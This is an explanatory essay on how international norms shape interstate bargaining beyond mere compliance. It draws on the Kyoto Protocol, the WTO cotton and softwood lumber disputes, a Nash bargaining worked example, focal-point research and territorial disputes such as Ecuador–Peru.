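# How international norms shape bargaining even when states aim to bend them

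## The claim, and why counting compliance misses it

International norms are shared expectations about how states should behave, for instance that they will respect their neighbours' borders or keep import tariffs under an agreed ceiling. Some are written into treaties or political declarations, and others are unwritten. No world government enforces them, so much of the scholarship on international law is about how often states comply. In *Beyond Compliance* (2010), the law professors Robert Howse and Ruti Teitel argued that this focus is too narrow. On their account, states not only obey or break norms but also "bargain in light of them, and around them".

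The reasoning comes from domestic law. The economist Ronald Coase showed that if bargaining cost nothing, people would reach the same efficient use of resources whatever legal rights they started with. Bargaining always costs something, so the starting rights affect where the parties end up. Howse and Teitel apply the point to states, and complain that scholars have largely neglected it there. If they are right, a rule can affect a deal that departs from it. A researcher who looks only for compliance will record such a deal as a breach or leave it out, and so miss how the rule affected the terms.

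### Rules, bending and the words around them

A norm becomes a rule when it has wording that diplomats can quote. A state complies when its behaviour matches what a rule requires, whatever its reasons. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, therefore distinguishes compliance from effectiveness, which he defines as the difference between how a state behaves under a law and how it would have behaved without that law.

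Bending a rule falls between obeying and breaking it. A state bends a rule when it acts against the rule's purpose while claiming to respect it, through reinterpretation, exceptions or loopholes. One form is letter compliance, where a state meets the exact wording but defeats the purpose. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, give an example from trade. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade treaty, forbade import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese steel, the Nixon administration's trade lawyers invented the "voluntary restraint agreement", under which Japanese firms promised to limit their own sales. Washington imposed no quota, though the firms might well have expected one if they had not volunteered. The Chayeses leave open whether this violated the treaty. Either way, the ban on quotas shaped the deal by giving the Americans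 a reason to seek a promise from private companies where a simple import limit would have been enough.

A state's negotiating position is what it asks for and the least it will accept. A justification is the reason it gives publicly for a demand or an act, to an audience that may reject it. In the steel case, the position was that imports had to come down, and the justification the arrangement made available was that no official quota existed.

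Rules also differ in legal force. A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges its parties to perform it in good faith. A political declaration may contain equally firm language without that obligation. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, is now trying to describe non-binding agreements. In *Non-legally binding international agreements*, Fife (2026) told the commission in June that its drafting committee had settled on describing them as written agreements that "as such" create no rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. The committee added "as such" because these agreements can still have legal relevance. Some members pointed out, for example, that one may count as evidence of how states understand a treaty.

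Norms can carry considerable weight even when they are not legally binding. Non-binding instruments may carry moral and political incentives to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements*. US regulations (eCFR) cite the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 as a standard example of a document with political or moral weight but no binding force. The Soviet bloc accepted basic human rights norms in the Act, but hardly any compliance followed. Howse and Teitel argue that it still mattered a good deal, because dissidents organised around it and governments that had signed it could no longer plausibly dismiss human rights as bourgeois ideology. They add that it "arguably" hastened the end of communism, which is harder to establish, but the point here doesn't depend on that.

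### A target met without effort

Meyer treats compliance and effectiveness as separate measures, so a rule can have high compliance but little effect, or the reverse. His example of high compliance with little effect is Russia's record under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The treaty limited greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012 relative to 1990, which for Russia was before the Soviet economy collapsed. Meyer notes that by the time Russia ratified the treaty, it had already achieved "(or from its point of view suffered)" huge reductions for unrelated reasons.

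The official figures support his claim. Russia emitted 3.36 billion tonnes in 1990 and 2.05 billion in 2000, according to the *Report of the technical review of the sixth national communication* (2015), published by the UN climate convention (UNFCCC). In 2005, when the Protocol entered into force, it emitted 2.14 billion, more than a third below the baseline. Russia had promised only to stay at the baseline. The UNFCCC's *Final compilation and accounting report for the Russian Federation* (2016) records emissions of 11.19 billion tonnes over the five years against an allowance of 16.62 billion. Russia therefore left about a third of its allowance unused, even though its annual emissions rose by some 7% between 2005 and 2012.

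Economic collapse does not fully explain why Russia's emissions stayed low, since by 2012 its economy was 16% larger than in 1990 while its emissions were 32% lower. But emissions fell before the treaty was in force, so full compliance is no evidence that the treaty caused the fall.

Russia was the clearest case of a wider pattern. In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016) found that every country with a target complied, once they counted the carbon units that countries could buy from one another. Nine of the 36 full participants needed such mechanisms to comply. Together the countries beat their joint commitment by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, but they attribute 2.2 billion of possible overachievement to "hot air", surplus allowances like Russia's that reflected no climate effort. Shishlov and colleagues did not try to measure what domestic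 climate policies achieved, so Kyoto may still have changed something, but a compliance rate of 100% cannot show whether it did.

States did bargain here, but earlier, over how to measure their commitments. Meyer points out that the choice of baseline often determines how demanding a commitment is, and gives an example from the acid rain talks, where the United States wanted the treaty to require the "best available technology". It had already installed much of that technology, so it would have met the standard largely without further action, whereas percentage cuts from the date of the talks could have cost it far more. A state that wins such an argument has secured much of its later compliance before the treaty exists.

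### A breach that the rule paid for

The cotton dispute between Brazil and the United States shows the opposite error. Brazil complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about American cotton subsidies and export credit guarantees, and in 2005 and again in 2008 the WTO found several of the programmes inconsistent with US commitments. In August 2009 its arbitrators set the limit on Brazil's retaliation. In June 2010 the two governments signed a framework agreement to avert the retaliation, which by then threatened about $800 million of American trade, according to the US trade representative's statement *United States and Brazil Reach Agreement to End WTO Cotton Dispute* (2014).

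The framework did not end the subsidies. The US agriculture secretary, Tom Vilsack, welcomed it in USTR's *US Brazil Agree Framework Regarding WTO Cotton Dispute* because it "allows us to maintain our programs" while avoiding immediate countermeasures. The United States instead paid $147 million a year for the benefit of Brazilian cotton growers, and then a final $300 million under a settlement in October 2014. In return, Brazil dropped the case, gave up its right to retaliate and promised not to bring new WTO cases against American cotton support while the current farm law lasted.

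A compliance study would count this as a long violation with an unsatisfactory ending, which is fair as far as it goes. Krzysztof Pelc, a political scientist at McGill University, wrote in Good Authority's *Why the deal to pay Brazil $300 million* that the United States was still flouting trade rules and had made only cosmetic reforms, though the trade representative's office called the changes to the programmes significant. But Pelc also noted that Washington would not have been paying Brazil at all if its policy had been lawful. Without the rule, there would have been no rulings or authorised retaliation, and it is hard to see why the US government would then send hundreds of millions of dollars to a foreign competitor's cotton industry.

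This effect was not a benign one for everybody. Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali, where more than ten million people depended on cotton, got nothing from the settlement and went on competing with subsidised American farmers. Filing their own case would have cost them a great deal of money and political goodwill. The rule moved the terms in favour of the country that could afford to use it, and its purpose, a fair market for all cotton growers, went largely unserved. (Howse and Teitel's own example of a bargain around a rule is the softwood lumber dispute, in which doubt about American compliance helped push Canada to settle.)

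### Whose reading of the rule?

Both cases take the rule's meaning as given, but often that meaning is itself in dispute. This is Howse and Teitel's deeper objection to compliance studies, which check behaviour against a meaning assumed to be stable and agreed. In Howse and Teitel's view, interpretation largely determines what a rule means in practice, and governments interpret rules with their own interests in mind.

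The WTO's agreement on intellectual property contains an exception that lets a government license production of a patented product, such as a medicine, without the owner's consent. The US government and the pharmaceutical industry persuaded many other governments that this exception was practically unusable, and the WTO's members eventually had to negotiate a further text to clarify it. A government that issued no such licences in the meantime would look perfectly compliant, but it would also have given up a freedom it had under the treaty and got nothing in return. Howse and Teitel use the term "ultracompliance" for effects that go beyond what a rule's makers plausibly intended.

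Apparent violations can mislead for the same reason. Meyer observes that states make and remake most international rules by negotiation, with no court to settle disagreements, so they use disputes about compliance to push for the interpretation they prefer. A state that seems to be breaking an agreement may be committed to it and merely want a larger share of the gains. The Chayeses add that agreements are often deliberately ambiguous, because negotiators who cannot agree on a point choose wording that each side can interpret its own way. Anyone counting violations of such a clause must first adopt one side's interpretation.

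### Can anyone know the compliance rate?

The best-known statement about compliance with international law comes from the American legal scholar Louis Henkin, who wrote in *How Nations Behave* that almost all nations observe almost all of international law "almost all of the time". People often repeat the remark, but the Chayeses reported in 1993 that, as far as they knew, nobody had supplied evidence for it, and they doubted that anyone could. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait, but over the same period it respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is unclear how many acts of compliance and how many violations to count. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, notes that a compliance rate needs a denominator, and that it is far from clear what the denominator would be.

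The Chayeses make the same criticism of Henkin's opponents, the realists, who explain world politics by power and interest. Realists hold that states keep their word only while it suits them, and no calculation could show that either. The Chayeses treat both views as background assumptions, which a scholar should choose for their usefulness. They choose a general tendency to comply because they want to know how to improve treaties. Their strongest circumstantial evidence for a sense of obligation is the care that states take in drafting treaties. Foreign ministries would hardly spend years wording commitments that they expected to constrain nobody. This is evidence about bargaining, and it fits Howse and Teitel's claim at least as well as Henkin's.

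Counting compliance works in narrower settings. Simmons notes that researchers can often establish how regularly states carry out the rulings of courts and panels, because a ruling demands something specific. But the sample is probably biased, since governments that submit to a ruling tend to be already willing to make concessions. Howse and Teitel also accept that compliance matters greatly where each side's restraint depends on the other's, as in disarmament, where a state that honours the treaty while its rival secretly arms could face disaster. The disagreement is over what else to look for, and Howse and Teitel report in *Posner's Missing Concept of Law* that even their critic Eric Posner agrees that scholars should attend to all of international law's effects.

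### Three effects on a bargain

Meyer's test for effectiveness suggests comparing a negotiation held under a rule with the same negotiation without it. The difference could show up in three places.

The first is the fallback, meaning what each side expects to get if the talks fail. Once the arbitrators had ruled on cotton, the United States faced retaliation if talks failed, and Brazil had the right to impose it. This could change the terms of a settlement even if neither country liked the rule or followed it.

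A rule can also affect which settlement stands out, without making either side stronger. In many bargains, both sides would prefer any of a range of outcomes to no deal, but they have trouble choosing one. Some scholars whom Simmons reviews argue that international institutions help by supplying a focal point, a solution that each side expects the other to expect. Two states dividing a fishing ground might settle on a line from an old treaty because it is already there, even if the treaty no longer binds them.

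Norms also affect what a government can say in public. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, State Department lawyers advised that the United States could lawfully use force against the Soviet missiles only with the approval of the Organization of American States, the regional body. The Chayeses count this advice among the arguments that led to a naval quarantine rather than an air strike as the initial response, though they think it would be foolish to claim that it determined President Kennedy's decision. Robert Kennedy later said that the organisation's vote "gave a legal basis for the quarantine". Many international lawyers rejected that legal case, but the administration had still sought a course of action it could defend in legal terms, which a record of who complied with the UN Charter would not show.

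## How a rule changes what each side expects if talks fail

The standard account of how law changes each side's fallback comes from research on divorce. In the United States in the 1970s, couples fought out a dispute in court in probably fewer than one divorce in ten. Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979) argued in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* that the law also affected the rest. Each spouse has some idea of what a judge would order if they failed to agree, and this expected order gives each of them "bargaining chips".

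Suppose the law always gives mothers custody and allows fathers two weekends a month. A father who wants more time has to offer something in return, perhaps money, because the mother can refuse and keep what a court would give her. A mother who finds full custody exhausting might accept less money, or even pay, if he takes the child more often. The law affects the arrangement they reach, even if no judge would have ordered it.

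Mnookin and Kornhauser listed other influences on a deal besides the expected ruling: what each parent wants, how uncertain the ruling is and how each parent feels about risk, what going to court costs, and strategic behaviour. They conceded that no theory of bargaining could confidently predict how a change in the law would change the deals. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, a later study drawing on interviews with a small sample of divorced men and women, still called the extent of the law's effect "an open question". It hypothesised that the effect depends on how people frame their claims, how they use lawyers and whom they turn to for information.

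A court can send the sheriff if a divorced parent ignores its order, but international tribunals have no similar way to enforce their rulings, so a government that loses a case may simply carry on. A rule can still change the bargain as long as there is some chance that the loser will obey, and a small model shows by how much.

### A worked example

The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to the bargaining problem in 1950. In its simplest form, each side gets its fallback plus half of what a deal saves. (More generally, the Nash solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. When they are dividing something like money, this comes to the same thing.)

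Suppose a weaker and a stronger state dispute a prize worth 100. A fight, such as a tariff war, would leave the weaker state with 30 and the stronger with 50, and waste the remaining 20. A deal saves that 20, so each side adds 10 to its fallback and they settle at 40 and 60.

Now add a rule and a tribunal that applies it. The tribunal would rule for the weaker state with probability 0.7, and the stronger state would obey such a ruling with probability 0.5. If it obeyed, the weaker state would end up with 70 and the stronger with 10. In every other case they would fight as before. The chance of a favourable ruling that the stronger state obeys is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, which gives these fallbacks:

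- Weaker state: 0.35 × 70 + 0.65 × 30 = 44
- Stronger state: 0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 50 = 36

A deal still saves 20, so they settle at 54 and 46. The rule has moved 14 points to the weaker state, even though neither state has gone to the tribunal or obeyed the rule.

The size of the shift depends on the chance of obedience:

| Chance that the stronger state obeys | Fallbacks (weaker, stronger) | Settlement (weaker, stronger) |
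|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30, 50 | 40, 60 |
| 0.25 | 37, 43 | 47, 53 |
| 0.5 | 44, 36 | 54, 46 |
| 0.75 | 51, 29 | 61, 39 |
| 1 | 58, 22 | 68, 32 |

Even if the stronger state would ignore three adverse rulings out of four, the weaker state gets 47 instead of 40. If the stronger state would never obey a ruling, the rule doesn't change what either side expects if talks fail, though it might still help by singling out one of many possible settlements.

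The example leaves out the cost of suing. If a case costs the weaker state 10, its fallback drops from 44 to 34 and the settlement from 54 to 49. If the case costs more than 14, suing is worse for the weaker state than fighting, so its threat to sue is not credible and the settlement returns to 40. The four African cotton producers were in roughly this position, since a case of their own would have been very expensive for them.

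A side's attitude to risk also affects what it will accept. Mnookin and Kornhauser considered a proposal that equally suitable parents should draw straws for full custody. On average each parent would get half, but a parent who dreads losing the child altogether might accept less than half to avoid the draw. In the same way, a weaker state that could not risk ending up with 30 would treat its gamble as worth less than 44.

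The two states also need similar views of how likely the stronger one is to obey the rule. Suppose the weaker state is certain that the stronger one would obey, while the stronger state is certain that it would not. If talks fail, the weaker state then expects to get 58 and the stronger state expects to get 50. Together they expect 108 from a prize of 100, so no deal can give both states as much as they expect from letting the talks fail. Doubt about a rule's force can therefore cause a dispute to escalate. Rulings may reduce this problem by showing everyone how the law applies. *Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma 2026) cites research by Kucik on the WTO, which found that earlier rulings make early settlement of later disputes significantly more likely.

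### Six hundred trade disputes

Trade is a good place to look for this effect because its tribunals have issued rulings for decades without any power to enforce them. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, Busch and Reinhardt studied more than 600 disputes between 1948 and 1999 under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and then the WTO. They traced how far the disputes escalated and how they ended, and they report that the evidence is consistent with a theory of how governments settle when the institution cannot enforce its decisions.

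That is encouraging but not proof. A government that settles early may fear the ruling or the loss of access to the other side's market, and outsiders can't always tell which. The disputes also aren't a random sample of violations. According to the research that Comerma reviews, governments file when they expect the political and economic return to justify the cost, and large, wealthy and experienced members file most. Countries with a clear stake in a case often stay out of it, because a win can benefit many exporters while each participant bears its own costs. A rule may therefore do little for states that cannot credibly threaten to use it.

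More recent figures have a similar limitation. Comerma compiled all 327 WTO complaints against the United States, the European Union, China and Russia between 1995 and September 2025. About half ended in what Comerma counts as a resolution, including 46% of those against the United States, 47% against China and 52% against the EU. But resolutions include settlements, withdrawn complaints and compliance after a ruling, so the figures don't show who gave up what. Tracing the money in a single dispute helps show that.

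### Four billion dollars of lumber duties

American lumber producers have argued since the early 1980s that Canada subsidises its sawmills. The provinces own about 90% of Canada's timberland, and the American producers consider the provinces' harvesting fees too low. In May 2002, Washington imposed duties averaging 27% on Canadian softwood lumber. It could do so only if the imports injured American producers or threatened to, and the US International Trade Commission had found a threat.

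Canada challenged the duties under two sets of rules with different remedies. Feldman (2017), who led Canada's negotiating team for part of the dispute, explains the difference in *Softwood Lumber*. A WTO panel could call on the United States to change its measures, and Canada could eventually retaliate if the United States refused, but the WTO does not refund duties. Panels under Chapter 19 of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) reviewed whether the American agencies had followed American law. If the agencies had not, the companies that had paid the duties were entitled to refunds.

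Canada won most of its cases but still did not get a refund. The NAFTA panel rejected the finding of a threat three times, and the third time it directed the commission to reverse it. The commission complied in September 2004, though it disagreed with the panel. Two months later it issued a new finding of threat in response to a WTO ruling that had also favored Canada. A NAFTA appeals committee upheld Canada's victory in August 2005. That same month, however, a WTO panel provisionally accepted the commission's new finding, and the United States refused to refund anything.

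By 2006 the duties had reached roughly $5 billion. The settlement that took effect that October returned about $4 billion to the companies that had paid. The remaining fifth went to lumber-related bodies and initiatives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Softwood Lumber Imports from Canada*. The United States revoked the duties, and Canada ended its litigation and agreed to tax its lumber exports at rates that varied with the price, with lower rates for regions that also accepted volume limits. It is hard to call this compliance by either side, since Washington had not accepted the rulings against it and Canada had agreed to restrict a trade that NAFTA had made free of tariffs.

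Feldman considers Chapter 19 key to the return of the money. Feldman was not a neutral witness, and was writing while Washington was trying to abolish Chapter 19 in a renegotiation of NAFTA, but the argument is persuasive on this point. The US government already held the cash, and the WTO gave Canada no claim to it. Without a rule requiring refunds, it is difficult to see why Canadian companies would have recovered 80% of the money. The deal also included the export taxes and an end to the litigation, so the 80% share does not mean that both sides put Canada's chance of a full refund at 80%.

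Politics had more influence on other parts of the settlement. Canada's new prime minister, Stephen Harper, was eager to end the dispute, and Feldman writes that a deal also required President George W. Bush to use political capital to win over the American industry. The refund claim even made agreement harder at times, because American producers worried that such a large refund would help their Canadian rivals survive a downturn. Pursuing the claim was also expensive, as Canadian governments, associations and companies spent an estimated $500 million or more on the dispute.

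Earlier rounds of the same dispute offer a rough comparison. In 1986, when there were no binational panels, Canada agreed to a 15% export tax the day before the US Commerce Department was due to issue its final decision on subsidies. When the department imposed a duty in 1992, Canada could challenge it before a panel under the new US–Canada free trade agreement. The panel ordered the department to find no subsidy, and the United States revoked the duty in 1994.

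The American industry then filed a lawsuit arguing that the panels were unconstitutional. The President also sent Congress a document indicating that Canadian lumber could face duties again. The Congressional Research Service says that these two events led Canada to negotiate, and in 1996 Canada accepted limits on its exports. According to the case note *Softwood Lumber Dispute (2001-2006). Canada v. United States* (2006), the industry filed another constitutional challenge in September 2005, a month after the NAFTA appeals committee had ruled for Canada. The model suggests that this might help the industry even if the lawsuit had little chance of success, because anything that makes a future ruling less likely to hold lowers what the other side can expect if talks fail, and therefore what it will accept in a settlement.

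### After 2019: appeals into the void

Something similar has since happened to the WTO as a whole. The United States repeatedly blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, which heard appeals from first-instance panels. By December 2019 the body no longer had the three members it needed to hear a case. The panels still work, but a government that loses before one can file an appeal that the Appellate Body cannot hear, which trade lawyers call appealing "into the void". The WTO authorises remedies only once appeals are over, so the panel's ruling has no consequences.

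Pahis (2024), in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, found that panels issued 25 reports from 2020 to 2022 and that 18 were appealed into the void. Respondents filed 17 of those 18 appeals, as expected, since a complainant gains nothing by freezing a case it wants to win. If four out of five adverse rulings were blocked this way, the chance of obedience in the worked example would fall from 0.5 to 0.1, and the settlement would fall from 54 to just under 43, close to what the weaker state would get with no rule.

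Over the same three years, governments began about seven new disputes a year, compared with an average of 24 over the previous quarter-century. Comerma counts 51 complaints against the four big powers in 2016–2020 and 30 from 2021 to September 2025. Complaints against the United States fell from 32 to 9, while those against the EU rose from 5 to 11. The EU has joined an arrangement for binding appeals and the United States has not, so governments may be suing where a ruling is still useful. But the earlier period includes a burst of complaints about the first Trump administration's tariffs, so complaints against the United States would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

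The arrangement is meant to restore the old fallback of a binding ruling by agreement. Nineteen WTO members, including the EU and China, announced it in April 2020, and by the end of 2023 it had 26. They promise in advance to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitration. Pahis stresses that before a dispute arises, a government doesn't know whether it will be suing or defending, so it has reason to want binding rulings. Once it has lost a case, it would rather be able to block the ruling with an appeal that no one can hear. Costa Rica joined while Mexico was already suing it over restrictions on avocados. When the panel ruled for Mexico in 2022, Costa Rica did not appeal and agreed to comply. It might well have chosen differently if it could have blocked the ruling.

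Turkey and the EU reached a similar result without a standing promise, since Turkey was not a member. Each had lost one case to the other, Turkey over medicines and the EU over steel. Once they had both reports, they agreed to arbitrate any appeal in either dispute. Pahis suggests that each gave up the chance to block the ruling against it in order to protect the ruling in its favor. A complainant could try to set up such an exchange by breaking a rule itself to invite a countersuit, though that could easily end in a trade war.

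The IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* (2023), by Robert Howse, who also argued against compliance studies, offers a more optimistic reading of the crisis. It points out that panels still treat the Appellate Body's past decisions as authoritative. If so, governments can still predict fairly well who would win. In the example, the 0.7 still holds but the 0.5 does not, at least for disputes outside the arrangement.

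In June 2025, the United States blocked a proposal by 130 members to restart appointments to the Appellate Body, for the 88th time by the Hinrich Foundation's count (2025). Comerma, writing in July 2026, still describes the body as paralysed and expects governments to rely more on bilateral power. Governments still file and resolve disputes, but neither Comerma nor Pahis compares settlement terms before and after 2019, so their figures cannot show whether weaker states now settle for less, as the model predicts.

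### Does the rule just repeat what power would have produced?

The model takes the rule as given, but states also negotiate the rules themselves. Steinberg (2002), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, examined how GATT and WTO members do this for trade. Formally they work by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. Steinberg found that members launched trade rounds through bargaining that respected this equality, with roughly balanced results at that stage. They closed the rounds, and so created the binding law, through bargaining in which the United States and the European Community used their power outside the rules. Those outcomes were lopsided and could leave some members worse off. Steinberg calls the consensus practice "organized hypocrisy".

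Large states can also use a new rule to remove other states' fallbacks. When the Uruguay Round created the WTO, developing countries that refused the new deal could not stay in the old GATT system with its narrower obligations. On this view, a tribunal that later applies the WTO's rules is partly enforcing terms that strong states won earlier, and the 0.7 in the example would more often belong to the stronger state.

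This seriously limits any claim that rules help the weak, and the lumber and cotton cases don't refute it, since Canada and Brazil are hardly weak. But it concerns how states make rules more than what happens afterwards. A government that dominated the drafting can still lose disputes under the rules, as the United States repeatedly did over cotton and lumber. It then bargained from a worse position than its economic weight alone would have given it.

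The end of WTO appeals supports both sides of this argument. The United States stopped the system against the wishes of 130 other members, using a consensus rule that in theory gives every state the same veto. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) observes that members differ in their ability to maintain a veto. A small country would have found it much harder to hold out for years. But if rulings had merely repeated what American power would have produced anyway, Washington would have had less reason to disable the Appellate Body, which reviewed them. Washington also complained that the body missed its deadlines and gave opinions on questions it did not need to decide.

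### Bargaining harder over a deal that lasts

The political scientist James Fearon identifies a second limit in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). Many scholars had argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a state that cheats today loses the benefits of cooperation tomorrow. Fearon accepts this but points out that states must first agree on terms. There are nearly always several deals that both sides would prefer to none, and they disagree about which is best. If the deal will last, better terms are worth more, so each side has a reason to hold out for them.

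To illustrate this with the worked example, suppose the prize of 100 is available every year. Under the rule, the weaker state gets 54 a year with a deal and 44 without one, so it loses 10 by delaying a year. Suppose waiting that year would get it 59 a year from then on. If there are only two years in total, it would gain just 5 by waiting, less than it loses. Over ten years, it would gain 45. The stronger state can make the same calculation, so both may hold out and forgo the savings from a deal. Fearon thinks this may explain the early arms competition of the Cold War better than the older theory does.

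The more firmly a rule will bind states, the harder they may fight over its wording, and the less likely they are to agree on one. Negotiators on autonomous weapons, for example, have reason to contest a phrase they expect to live with for decades.

Rules still affect each side's fallback under Fearon's argument, because states would have no reason to hold out for better wording if they expected it to change nothing. Holding out also benefits a state most when each side is unsure how little the other would accept. A tribunal with a settled body of rulings can reduce that uncertainty, at least for disputes about an existing rule.

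States can also agree to a shorter deal, which lowers the stakes of each negotiation but brings the next one closer. Canada and the United States have tried this with lumber. Their 1996 agreement expired on 31 March 2001, and American producers filed new petitions immediately. The 2006 agreement lapsed in 2015, and by autumn 2017 most Canadian exporters again faced combined duties of about 27%.

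## How a rule singles out one settlement among many

In the worked example, the two states split the savings from a deal evenly, but they could split them differently. With fallbacks of 44 and 36, both do better than they would by fighting if the weaker state gets anything between 44 and 64. Each state wants the end of the range that favors it and, as Fearon warned, may hold out for it. They may settle sooner if one deal stands out from the rest.

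The economist Thomas Schelling explained how one settlement can stand out among many in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He tried several puzzles on people he knew. In one, two players who could not communicate each had to name "heads" or "tails", and both won a prize if their answers matched. Heads is no better than tails, but 36 of 42 people chose it. When he asked where they would meet someone in New York City with no place agreed in advance, most chose Grand Central Station. Schelling called such answers focal points. Each player chooses one only because they expect the other to choose it too.

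Negotiators have a harder task, because they also disagree about which outcome is best. Schelling also tested a version with this conflict, in which matching on heads paid one player $3 and the other $2, and matching on tails paid the reverse. If all the players had held out for the larger prize, no pair would have matched. But 16 of the 22 players who preferred heads chose it, and so did 15 of the 22 who preferred tails, presumably because $2 is better than nothing. Paired at random, they would have matched about 58% of the time, compared with about 75% in the version without a conflict.

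### Why a rule can do this without a court

A legal rule has some of the same advantages as "heads", even without a court. It is public, it usually existed before the dispute, and each side knows that the other has read it.

Richard McAdams and Janice Nadler tested the idea in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (2005). Their subjects played a game in which each player could press a claim or back down. Pressing paid best if the other player backed down, but both did badly if both pressed. Some pairs received a message that pointed to one of the two peaceful outcomes, in which one named player pressed and the other backed down. Nobody punished players who ignored the message, but that outcome became more common, even when a random spinner had selected it. Students playing for small sums differ greatly from governments disputing a province, but the experiment removed the threat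 of enforcement completely, which is almost impossible with real treaties.

An unenforced rule can serve as a focal point only within the range of settlements that both sides prefer to a fight, and that range depends on their power. In the version of the worked example where the rule has no chance of being obeyed, the weaker state has a fallback of 30, the stronger state has a fallback of 50, and the weaker state gets 40 in the settlement. An old treaty line that would give the weaker state 48 could raise its share by 8 points, even though no one would enforce the treaty. If the line would give it 70, the stronger state would reject it, because it would be left with 30 and would rather fight.

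### Territorial disputes since 1945

The best evidence on legal focal points comes from territorial disputes. Claims to territory rest mainly on treaties, boundaries inherited from colonial rulers and effective control, so lawyers can often say which state has the better case. Huth, Croco and Appel (2011), in *Does International Law Promote the Peaceful Settlement of International Disputes?*, studied such disputes from 1945 to 2000. There were 82 between 1960 and 2000 alone.

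Huth and colleagues treat law as a focal point only when the legal principles relevant to a dispute are unambiguous and clearly favour one side. They then asked whether disputes with a focal point went differently at three stages: whether states tried to change the territorial status quo by negotiation or by force, whether they reached a final settlement, and whether they preferred a court or arbitrator to bilateral talks. They found strong and consistent support for their hypotheses that clear law promotes peaceful resolution.

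In their second study, *Bringing Law to the Table*, Huth, Croco and Appel (2013) examined every negotiated settlement of a territorial dispute in the same period. States with a strong legal advantage were more likely to secure favourable terms, and states without a strong claim were more likely to receive unfavourable ones. This finding is closer to Howse and Teitel's claim than the 2011 result because it concerns the content of bargains rather than whether states behaved peacefully.

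Some of what looks like the influence of law may come from possession, because a state that has governed a territory for decades has a better legal claim as a result, but also has troops and officials there. The legally favoured state might also get better terms because it would win in court, which would be the fallback effect again.

The second objection is weaker here than it would be in trade. A government can generally take another to the International Court of Justice only if both have accepted the court's jurisdiction, so many states with a good claim cannot credibly threaten to sue. McDowell (2018), in *Law, Settlement Failure, and the Timing of Litigation in Interstate Territorial Disputes*, also examined when states propose going to court. Failed attempts at settlement predicted such proposals, while clear legal arguments alone did not. Clear arguments, and particularly strong ones,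 increased the effect of earlier attempts to settle. But clarity mattered more than having the better case, which would be surprising if law were useful only to the likely winner.

Foreign investors offer another check. They have no claim to the land and gain nothing from the legal argument itself, but they lose money if war breaks out. Carter, Wellhausen and Huth (2019) argue in *International Law, Territorial Disputes, and Foreign Direct Investment* that investors have reason to invest more in a disputing country, even before any settlement, when features of the dispute point towards peace. The feature they study is a legal focal point. If outsiders can see how a dispute is likely to end, the governments involved probably can too.

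But a clear legal claim doesn't always calm a dispute. *When Law Deters and When It Provokes Force in Territorial Disputes*, which summarises further work by Huth, Croco and Appel, reports that a state with a clear legal advantage is less likely to use force first, because it has good reason to expect a favourable deal. Once a dispute has turned military, the same state is more willing to escalate.

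### Fifty-six years to reach a line already on paper

The border dispute between Ecuador and Peru shows how slowly a focal point can work. After a war in 1941, they signed the Rio Protocol of 1942, which set their border and made Argentina, Brazil, Chile and the United States its guarantors. Surveyors never finished marking one stretch in the Cordillera del Cóndor, and in 1960 Ecuador declared the Protocol void. The countries fought over the area again in 1981 and 1995. They signed a definitive settlement on 26 October 1998, after what USIP, a peace institute funded by the US Congress, calls nearly six decades of sporadic warfare.

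Under the settlement, the border followed the Protocol. Ecuador received access to navigation on the Amazon and private ownership of one square kilometre at Tiwinza, where its soldiers had fought in 1995, but the land stayed under Peruvian sovereignty. Peru had the better legal claim and got the border it wanted, as the 2013 study would predict. It also had the stronger army for most of the period, so the effects of law and power cannot be separated in this case. The Protocol clearly supplied a particular line, without which the guarantors would have had to argue for a border of their own design.

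Ecuador would have had difficulty getting the extra terms from a court. The Carter Center's *Solving Territorial Conflicts* observes that a territorial conflict often needs a solution in which neither side loses, which judges have difficulty producing because they usually have to take a legalistic approach. Negotiators can use the law to set the border and then compensate the loser with something else.

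### Which options reach the table

Before the parties have a known range of deals to choose from, a norm can also influence which subjects they think of negotiating about and which options anyone proposes.

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro studied three attempts to limit warfare between Britain and Germany in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995). Before the Second World War, governments had singled out submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and the use of gas as things that needed restricting. The limits had different fates:

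| Kind of warfare | Limit in 1939 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | A 1936 protocol: no sinking before passengers and crew were safe, with narrow exceptions | Germany moved to sinking without warning within months |
| Bombing of cities | No treaty in force; draft rules from 1923 and mutual pledges at the outbreak of war | By autumn 1940 each side was bombing the other's cities |
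| Chemical weapons | The 1925 Geneva Protocol against their use in war | Neither side used gas against the other on the battlefield |

Legro explains this pattern mainly by the culture of each military organisation, meaning its settled beliefs about how to fight. The German navy saw submarines as a way to destroy an enemy's trade, and the Royal Air Force had built itself around long-range bombing, so each pressed to escalate. Neither country's armed forces had much enthusiasm for gas. The strength of the rule does not explain the pattern, because the submarine protocol collapsed quickly even though it was precise and both governments had accepted it.

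States complied with only one of these three norms, and Legro would credit even that largely to military culture. But he does credit the prohibitions with singling out these forms of warfare for possible restraint. In September 1939, London and Berlin exchanged assurances about gas but not about artillery, which had killed far more soldiers in the First World War. Generals and admirals had more influence on whether those assurances then held.

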